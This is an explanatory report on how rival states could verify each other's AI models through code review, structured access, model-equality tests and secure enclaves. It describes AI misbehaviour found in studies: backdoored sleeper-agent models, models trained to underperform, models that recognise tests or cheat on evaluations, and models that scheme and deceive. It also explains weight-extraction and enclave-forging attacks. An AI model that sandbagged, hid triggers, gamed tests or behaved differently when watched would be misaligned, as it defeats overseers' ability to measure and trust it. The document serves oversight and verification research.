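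Microsoft's arrangement with China lasted much longer. Its Government Security Program began in 2003, and China was among the first countries to join. Officials could read the Windows source code under controlled conditions, and Microsoft opened a dedicated centre in Beijing in 2016. China kept using Windows, but it had few good alternatives, so it is hard to say how much the access mattered.

Access to the source code did not settle the question of trust either. The Chinese government apparently wanted to control or replace Windows more than it wanted to read the code. In 2014 it barred Windows 8 from government purchases. Microsoft then set up a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company to make a special edition of Windows 10 that gave officials more control over encryption and updates. In December 2023 new Chinese procurement rules favoured domestic operating systems.

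The Chinese case also illustrates the risk to the inspected company, since an examiner who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it. In a leaked 2009 cable, American diplomats expressed concern that China could use its access to Microsoft's code to prepare cyber attacks. Huawei took a similar risk in Britain, where its examiners reported flaws to an agency whose parent also conducts espionage.

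TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the most ambitious inspection. From 2022 it proposed that the American company Oracle should store its American users' data, review its source code, compile the app and send it to the app stores. Because Oracle would compile the app, ByteDance could not swap in a different version after the review. But a Justice Department official told a court in 2024 that the code ran to about two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review it. Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day, and programmers would have kept changing the code during the review.

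Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. On 22 January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American and other non-Chinese owners took over the protection of American users' data and the app's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture, and Oracle owns 15%. Oracle also reviews the venture's code and stores its data.

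Washington had not accepted inspection alone, but it accepted inspection as part of a change of ownership. Oracle is a poor model for State A's examiner because it would lose money if it reported something bad enough to close the app. State B also cannot reassure State A by selling a stake in its military models.

### What carries over to AI

Examiners could review State B's serving code much as the Banbury staff reviewed Huawei's code. Serving code is the software that receives a question, runs the model and returns the answer. The examiners would look for anything that sends some users to a different model, recognises State A's testers or alters an answer before returning it. If the build were reproducible, State B could register the hash of the approved binary alongside the commitment to its weights. This would support the claim that the public gets the registered model, though State A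 would still have to sample the answers to check that State B was using the approved software.

Reviewing the training code would be less informative. It could show which data State B meant to include and which behaviour it meant to reward, but the model's abilities depend on what it learned from the data. A short program that looks harmless can train a model on a library of weapons research, so the examiners would also need evidence about the data.

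Examiners could not fill the gap by reading the model's weights. A programmer gives a function a name and a purpose, so an examiner can notice when the name is misleading, but the individual numbers in a model have no such labels. Researchers can find patterns in the weights that correspond to some ideas, but cannot yet list everything that a model with hundreds of billions of weights has learned or would do.

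Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Such a model can run on the same program as a harmless one, so an examiner who read only the code would find nothing wrong. Code review therefore cannot replace State A's secret questions, though those could also miss a hidden trigger.

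Training has no cheap equivalent of a reproducible build. To confirm that the declared code and data produced the weights, an examiner would have to repeat the training, which could cost as much as the original run. The result might also differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Engineers can keep the order the same in every run, but this usually slows training.

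The check takes less computing if the weights are saved at regular intervals and the examiners repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches of training between saves. Suppose State B divides its training into 1,000 stretches and the examiners repeat 60. If State B cheated in 50 stretches, the examiners would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it cheated in only one, the chance would be 6%, and one stretch might be enough to teach the model something forbidden.

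The pace of code changes may be the hardest problem for human examiners. The NCSC aimed for an evaluation of each relevant Huawei product at least every two years, and in its busiest year the centre completed about one product evaluation per member of staff. An AI company may change its serving code every day. If each change needed approval, either the service would stop or the examiners would approve changes they had not read.

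State B could reduce the amount of code to inspect by separating the few thousand lines that load the weights, issue commitments and record requests from everything else. That part would change rarely, and both states would approve each new version before State B used it. The website, billing system and other software could change freely, as long as they could not alter the model or its answers without leaving a mismatch in the records. State B could install urgent security fixes at once, enter both the old and new hashes in the register, and give the examiners a day or two to review the change. State A would know exactly when the unapproved version had been running and could draw more of its sampled requests from that period.

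## Letting outside experts study a model without giving them a copy

Reading State B's code cannot show what its model has learned, so the examiners also have to work with the model itself. The weights can stay on State B's computers while the examiners send in questions or programs through a controlled interface and get results back. This is called structured access. What the examiners can find out depends on how much the interface lets them do.

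### Five levels of access

Each level in the table usually includes the abilities in the rows above it.

| Level | What the examiner can do | What it can help settle | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text queries | Send questions and read answers | Whether the model gives forbidden answers to these questions | Answers that a rival could use to train an imitation |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | How close the model came to a different answer | The width of the model and part of its last layer |
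| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further | Whether it has knowledge that it normally withholds | A version without safeguards |
| Activations and gradients | Read and change the numbers inside the model as it runs | Whether it processes honest and deliberate mistakes differently | The weights, if nobody limits the results |
| Full weights on the owner's premises | Use any tool on the model | Questions that nobody foresaw | The whole model, if someone smuggles out a copy |

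Text queries can prove that a model will give a forbidden answer, but no number of them can prove that it never will, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). State A would find the answers especially hard to interpret, because a score below 20 could come from ignorance, refusals or deliberate mistakes.

Output probabilities help a little in judging what a model knows. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the right answer is C and the model writes A, the probabilities show whether C had a 1% chance or a 45% chance, which can't be seen from the text alone. If C often came a close second, the model probably knows more than its score suggests.

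They also give away part of the model. In its last step, the model multiplies a list *h* of *d* internal numbers by a matrix *W* with one row for each token. The result is a list of scores, which a simple formula turns into probabilities:

*z* = *Wh*.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the model's hidden dimension *d* is only a few thousand. However many prompts an outsider tries, at most *d* of the lists of token scores will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent lists reveals *d*, and further algebra recovers the last layer's weight matrix *W* up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues (2024) did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last layer is useless alone, but the result shows that even a narrow interface can leak weights.

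Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a developer has taught a model to withhold. In an exercise the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained some of five models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Questioning the models failed when one imitated a weaker model well. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

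State A could accept that ambiguity, because it wants to measure the weapons knowledge in State B's model and one example is unlikely to add much. If the score jumped from 15 to 60 after one example, most of the knowledge was probably there already. However, State A would have to reveal that example to State B, and the examiners would have to make sure that State B deleted the altered model.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between question and answer, and gradients measure how much the output would change if a given number in the computation changed slightly. With gradients, examiners can search directly for prompts that make the model misbehave, including gibberish that no human tester would think of. Activations can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics.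 If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

Giving examiners unlimited access to activations would amount to giving them the weights. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply an input list *x* by a weight matrix *M* to give an output list *y*. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. An examiner who collected *x* and *y* for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs could find all the layer's weights by solving simultaneous equations. Those lists would contain 200 million numbers, so a limit on the volume of results would stop the attack. If the examiners could take out only 1 megabyte a day, removing a model with 500 billion 16-bit weights would take about 2,700 years. A short secret could still get out.

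Casper and colleagues' list of the tests possible with each kind of access shows that an interface that runs any program on the model but prevents copying allows every test on the model itself that full access to the weights does. A visit to State B's premises is more flexible than the interface and would let the examiners confirm for themselves which weights they are testing.

The same paper distinguishes access to the model from access to related sources, such as training data, internal test results and staff. These can matter as much as the model. For example, examiners who know how State B tried to remove weapons knowledge can concentrate on what that method tends to miss.

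### From GPT-3 to the argument over audits

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea of letting people use a model without giving them a copy. The leading example at the time was GPT-3. OpenAI let approved customers use it through an interface and could monitor them, change the rules or cut them off. Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse by customers, and audits were a secondary benefit. He argued that a file of weights is both information and a tool, and that its owner can let others use the tool without giving them the information.

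Withholding part of the information works badly by comparison. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

Shevlane also described two arrangements that resemble an intermediary. In one, an outside researcher could upload a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and send back the results. In the other, a central organisation could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may do what with each model.

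Two years later, auditors of the leading closed models still had little beyond text queries and some documents. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit, and that every audit should state what access the auditors had. Some companies preferred to limit access. In 2021, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

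*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) rates text queries more highly because they work on any kind of model, carry less risk for the owner, and show how the system behaves in practice. The paper treats them as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. Queries give good evidence of what the public can get from State B's service, but poor evidence of what the weights contain, which is what State A's weapons test is meant to establish.

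### Running an outsider's code on a hosted model

Researchers have since built something close to Shevlane's first arrangement. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an American research service that runs other people's experiments on large models, and NNsight is the free software library they use to write them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment works:

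1. The researcher writes a program as if the model were on their own computer.
2. NNsight records the program as a graph of operations, which lists the internal numbers to read, the ones to change and the calculations to make.
3. The researcher sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the model's own computation at the right points.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

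In one demonstration, a few lines of code force three neurons in a Llama model to stay active. The model then completes "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The change lasts only for that experiment, so many researchers can share one loaded model without affecting each other's experiments.

NDIF exists to save researchers the cost of running large models, and it hosts only models whose weights are already public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adapt the system for secret models. The companies would have to add a strict filter, because a researcher can currently ask for almost any number from inside the model. Anthropic had a similar tool for its own staff by 2021, so the reluctance to offer one to outsiders probably comes more from secrecy and cost than from missing technology.

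This kind of service protects the model much better than it protects the test. Whoever runs the server can read the graph, so State B would see exactly what State A was looking for. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which auditors develop their programs on a mock model and submit only the finished version. State B would then see less of their trial and error but would still see the final test.

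### What government testers received

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get more than an ordinary customer but usually less than a company's own staff. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that it had worked with both, and that outside assessors could test early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training.)

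In September 2025, Anthropic said that the two institutes had tested versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, and had seen its safety filters' scores. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

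Testers often need the safeguards switched off, because otherwise they measure the filters and learn little about the model. In 2026 the UK institute ran cyber tests with OpenAI's filters disabled and internet access on, to imitate a real attacker. OpenAI disclosed this in an account of incidents during outside testing, which shows that the method is risky.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had downloaded the full weights and run the models on its own servers. It needed no permission because DeepSeek had published the weights. State A could evaluate State B's models this way only if State B published their weights too.

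### What METR saw and what it could publish

In 2025 METR read GPT-5's reasoning, the working text a model writes before its answer, and caught many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR again relied partly on OpenAI's statements when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Such statements are useful between parties that broadly trust each other, but State A could not accept them without evidence.

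For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them hard to shut down.

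The companies could not veto that report, but each could leave the exercise at any time without METR telling anyone. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and barely relevant to its conclusions, partly to keep good relations with the companies. An inspector working for State A and State B should not depend on either state's goodwill in this way.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. A verifier who received only a final score would not have known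 how heavily it depended on how METR counted cheating.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR (2026) had only ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through an interface and used five tasks. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used Anthropic's internal report as its only evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

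In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced deeper, "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

The first results show the limits of such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing information that could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

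OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

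An evaluator can use private access to criticise its host. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey cited there was weak evidence. But Anthropic agreed to that review voluntarily, and State B could refuse a later review unless its agreement with State A guaranteed access.

Every evaluator with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but described both incidents as near misses.

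### Secure data rooms at statistics offices

National statistics offices have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Economists want to study individual tax records or company accounts that the offices have promised to keep secret. In the early 2000s, Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a set of checks, now called the Five Safes, that many countries use. The checks cover the people, the project, the setting, the data and the outputs.

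A researcher in Britain who wants to study personal records with the names removed has to complete training, pass a test and sign a declaration. A panel considers whether the project serves the public good. The researcher then works in a secure room or through an approved connection and cannot copy anything out. Staff check every table or graph before releasing it. Someone who unlawfully discloses personal information can go to prison for up to two years. In American data rooms, researchers swear a lifelong oath of secrecy and risk up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine if they break it.

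Checking the outputs takes skill, because two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose one table reports that 12 firms in a town paid £48 million in wages, and another that the 11 firms with fewer than 500 workers paid £30 million. Both tables cover more than the common minimum of ten firms, yet subtracting one total from the other shows that the largest firm paid £18 million. The checkers therefore have to compare each new output with earlier ones. State B's model would need the same precaution, since its scores on 100 questions and on 99 of them would together reveal its score on the remaining one.

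Some offices don't let researchers into the room. Researchers send programs to the Luxembourg Income Study, which holds household surveys from dozens of countries. It runs the programs on records the researchers can't see and returns only summary results. This is Shevlane's first arrangement applied to income data, and economists have published a large body of work with it.

The comparison does not extend to who should check the outputs. A statistics office rarely minds what a study of wages concludes, but State B cares a great deal about its model's score. If State B's staff checked the outputs, they could call an unwelcome result confidential. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. For the two states, the joint commission's examiners should decide, using a list of permitted objections that excludes embarrassment.

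### Swapped models and watched tests

If the model stays on State B's computers, State B can connect the interface to a different model. The tested and released versions can differ even when nobody intends to cheat. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version after further training, so Apollo's finding no longer applied to the released model. METR (2026) likewise tested a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it labels "Model 3 Early" in its later report.

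The examiners can themselves compute the hash of the weights on State B's premises, using a machine they have inspected, and compare it with the register. To check whether the public service runs the registered model, they can compare the replies each gives. Suppose that, when asked for a number from 1 to 10, the registered model picks 7 in 60% of its replies and the public one in 40%. With 200 replies from each, that gap is about four times the expected sampling error, so chance is a poor explanation.

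*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a more general version of this comparison to companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. Customers can run such a test without the seller's help. But a difference is grounds for an inquiry rather than proof of wrongdoing, because it may have an innocent cause, such as rounding the weights to save memory. A match is also limited evidence, because a sample of ordinary questions would probably not activate a rare hidden trigger.

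Stronger methods tie each answer to particular weights. Participants at a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed several such methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods. Such proof is also commercially useful because it can help a company tell whether an intruder has altered its model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

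State B can also see the test questions, because its servers receive every one. A promise not to keep records is almost impossible to verify from outside. Mixing the weapons questions with thousands of harmless ones would not hide them either, because a simple program could pick them out by subject. State A could instead use each question only once. A collection of 2,000 questions would be enough for 20 checks of 100 questions each, as long as State B could not guess the remaining questions from the ones it had seen.

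Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model because it so often remarked that it was probably being tested. Deeper access can help evaluators deal with this problem by allowing experiments that are impossible with text queries alone. In one such experiment, described in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so the ordinary tests had probably made it look slightly better than it was.

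Neither state will put its secrets on the other's computer, so they need a computer that neither can read while it runs. OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic tried this approach in their demonstration.

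## Running the check inside a secure enclave

Chipmakers designed secure enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and do not want its staff to read their data. In that arrangement only the customer has a secret to protect, whereas State A and State B each have one to keep from the other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can protect two secrets using an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that accepts two numbers, reports who has more and deletes everything. Once the chip has attested that the enclave is running this program and nothing else, each can send in a balance. State A and State B would do the same with a set of questions and a model in place of the balances.

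### The procedure and what each step relies on

1. **Both states approve the program.** It loads a model, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases a verdict. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by a security company and an AI developer for running models in enclaves, keeps all secrets out of the program, because anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them. Both states can therefore read every line. This step relies on the reviewers' skill, and on a reproducible build to show that the binary came from the code they read.

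2. **The chip measures the software as it loads.** Each layer, from the firmware up to the approved program, computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The enclave also generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can unlock it. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes and the public key. This relies on the processor and its lowest layers of firmware, whose code the vendor keeps secret.

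3. **Each state checks the report.** State A sends a random number for the chip to include, so that State B cannot replay an old report. Both states then check the signature and the hashes. They rely on the vendor's certificate, which vouches for the chip's key, and on an up-to-date list of firmware versions with known flaws.

4. **Each state releases its key.** The encrypted weights and questions can already be on the machine, since nobody can read them yet. State B's key server checks the report, locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. State A's server does the same with the key to the questions. The public key has to be in the signed report, because otherwise State B could show State A a genuine report and then supply a public key of its own. This step relies on the key servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who can edit the rule about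 who receives a key can claim the key, so each state should run its own server instead of leaving the job to a cloud company.

5. **The test runs.** The enclave decrypts both files, checks them against the commitments and puts the 100 questions to the model. A large model needs AI chips as well as an ordinary processor, so those chips need enclaves of their own and an encrypted link to the processor's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also run the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment within the enclave, so that neither side's files can tamper with the program around them. If any one of these protections fails, a secret may leak or the score may be wrong.

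6. **A signed result leaves.** Each state receives "Below 20", "20 or more" or "No result", with a signed statement that ties the verdict to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the program. This relies on the same signing key as the report in step 3.

7. **The enclave erases its contents.** The chip creates a new key for its memory at every start and destroys it at shutdown, so anything left in memory becomes unreadable. The encrypted files outside the enclave survive, however. Someone who kept a copy could read it years later if the key leaked or the encryption failed.

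One state, or someone acting for both, has to host the machine. Trask and colleagues give the host only one privilege, which is to switch the enclave off. If State B were the host, it could not use this privilege to stop a test its model was failing, because it could not see the score during the test. But a host also controls the network, so State B could read its own copy of the verdict and block State A's. The enclave could prevent this by sending the verdict to State A first and waiting for a signed receipt before sending it to State B.

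State B may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model, because that code reveals how the model is built. Trask and colleagues would let State B black out those lines if a tool confirms that they call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This keeps State A's questions from leaking, but hidden code that does only arithmetic could still recognise a question about weapons and make the model give a wrong answer. State A could ask State B to register the hidden code together with the weights, so that the public service would have to use the same code.

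### From stand-ins to real secrets

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The partners used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Each side also supplied a mock file with invented contents in the same format, so that a researcher could write and debug the test without seeing the other side's actual file.

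Both sides then approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and computing took 71 seconds, and the partners spent the rest preparing the test and agreeing to it. The pilot showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together, but neither had anything to lose if the enclave leaked.

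Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, measured the overhead of using an enclave. They ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no AI chips. They compressed each weight to 4 bits to fit the model into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and replies to toxic messages.

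| | Processor with enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only a tenth, but it needed a larger machine, which made it 2.2 times as expensive. Using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip multiplied the cost by almost 22, and the two together made the enclave 48 times as expensive as the AI chip. (The overhead of 21.7 times that Schnabl and colleagues give in their summary leaves out the cost of the enclave.)

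At these rates, State A's 100 questions would take about seven and a half hours and cost $2.90, assuming 500 tokens for each question and answer. Re-running the 3,000 sampled requests at 1,000 tokens each would cost $174 but take 19 days. State B's model is probably far larger than the one in the prototype, so both tests would probably take longer and cost more. AI chips with their own enclaves remove most of this burden. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the slowdown on an H100.

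Compression is a more serious problem for a weapons test. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave do the compression and sign a statement linking the two versions, so State B could not substitute a different model. But the compressed model did worse on general knowledge, partly because it gave some answers the program could not read. A low score passes a weapons test, so any loss of ability helps State B. Its compressed model might pass with a score of 18 when its full model would fail with 22, so the check should run on the version the public uses.

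State A could also use the Cambridge design to check State B's first claim, that the public gets the registered model. The public service would itself run in an enclave, and each reply would come with a signed statement giving the model's hash and test score. State A's staff could pose as ordinary users and check these statements without re-running anything.

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI ran one evaluation using prompts that the benchmark group MLCommons had held back from all models. These prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other dangerous subjects. Singapore's AI Safety Institute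 ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 pilot had helped identify the features needed for work with real secrets.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the Gemini test. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with open software would have been too much work. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

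The last point matters most for State A. According to the paper, an enclave protects its user as long as the company running the computer and the company that made the chip do not collude. Google owned the model, ran the computer and vouched for the attestation, so it controlled most of the system meant to hide the questions from it. AVERI accepted this arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code, which seems reasonable for a test of a commercial model, but a rival state could not accept it.

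AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and marked them themselves, so they saw far more than a verdict. State B would object to this too, and would want the program to do the marking inside the enclave.

Size is a further obstacle because large models don't fit on one chip. The Gemini test used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 500 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips, with a protected connection between them. The timing of traffic between chips can reveal something about the model even when the traffic is encrypted. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many chips, though they regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

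### Confidential inference as a commercial product

AI companies have a business reason to improve enclaves, because customers want to use a model without letting the company read their messages. Engineers call running a model this way "confidential inference". Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have published designs for it and use them in products. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a reference design, not a working service.

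Their design can protect the user's messages, the model's weights or both. Its most useful advice for State B is about where to keep the key to the weights. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but the company could bypass its own rules. A server on State B's premises avoids that problem but has to check attestation reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to generate the key inside an enclave and never let it leave. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, meant for defence against states, in effect require this. This option is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key whenever they shut down.

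Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about old versions of the program. If the two states replace a flawed checking program but State B's key server still accepts the old program's hash, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and take the weights. The states therefore have to withdraw approval from a flawed program as carefully as they gave it. They also have to refuse any enclave running in debug mode, which lets programmers look inside.

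Even a large commercial review can leave out a component that the system's security depends on. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's service for handling private requests. They examined parts including the overall design, the encrypted channels and Google's own AI chips. But the agreed scope excluded the platform based on AMD's enclaves, so anyone who relies on the review still needs other grounds for trusting that platform.

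### When a genuine attestation misleads

An attestation covers only what the chip has hashed. If the program reads a setting from a file that nobody included in the measurement, State B can change the program's behaviour without changing its hash. For example, if the setting limits how many words the model may write, State B could make the limit so low that the model never reaches an answer. The model would then score zero, and the attestation would still be genuine. Gloria Z, who wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) during a fellowship at MIRI, considers such gaps perhaps the most likely failure. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed the same problem when it audited WhatsApp's design.

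Hashing the weights carelessly can cause similar trouble. Suppose the program writes the weights one after another, without separators, before hashing them. Weights of 12 and 3 would become 123, as would weights of 1 and 23, so two different models would have the same fingerprint however strong the hash function.

The hashes also describe the software only as it was at launch. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the operating system can alter the program while it runs, and the earlier report will still look correct. An administrator could do the same if the enclave accepted remote logins. Designers therefore remove logins, software installers and anything else that could change a running system.

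Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tried to alter its own surroundings, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. This would work only if the software were measured throughout the test, because a measurement taken at launch would not detect the change.

Every attestation depends on a certificate from the chipmaker, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Anyone who could get the chipmaker to certify a false key could sign a report about an enclave that does not exist. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. It is even harder to accept if one of the two states can give the chipmaker orders.

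### What physical access defeated in 2025

In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat leading enclaves. According to Intel (2025), the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted its older SGX enclaves on third-generation Xeon processors, which use an older type of memory. In October, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech presented the third, TEE.fail, which worked on servers with current DDR5 memory.

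SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two main technologies for running a whole virtual computer in an enclave. The researchers also obtained attestation keys that let them undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, so a job could appear to run in an enclave when it had none. Their equipment cost less than $1,000.

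Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel repeated that its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. That position is defensible for a product that cloud companies run in guarded buildings for customers who mainly fear hackers and dishonest administrators. It does not cover the case that matters to State A, where the adversary owns the building.

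The 2024 pilot used AMD's technology with an Nvidia H100, and the Gemini test used Intel's with the same chip. TEE.fail undermined both combinations. AVERI could not have detected an attack by Google on its own servers, though nobody has suggested that one happened.

If State B hosted the machine, it could extract the signing key and use it to forge an attestation for an ordinary computer. State A would check the attestation, find nothing wrong and release the key that decrypts its questions. If State A hosted the machine, it could obtain State B's weights in the same way. Losing the questions would be serious, but State A could write new ones, whereas State B could never recall a copied model.

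Besides keeping the machine in a jointly guarded room, the two states would have to draw up a list of particular chips, seal them before either side had been alone with them, and reject reports from any other chip. An attestation normally shows only that the report came from some genuine chip, so State B could otherwise buy another chip of the same type, extract its key at home and use it to fake a report.

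Running the check on two different makes of enclave would make a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Schnabl and colleagues point out that someone would have to break both to falsify the result, but breaking either one would expose the secrets. Suppose each make has a 10% chance of being secretly broken, independently of the other. Adding the second make then cuts the chance of an undetected false result from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 19%. Using a larger team of human examiners involves the same tradeoff.

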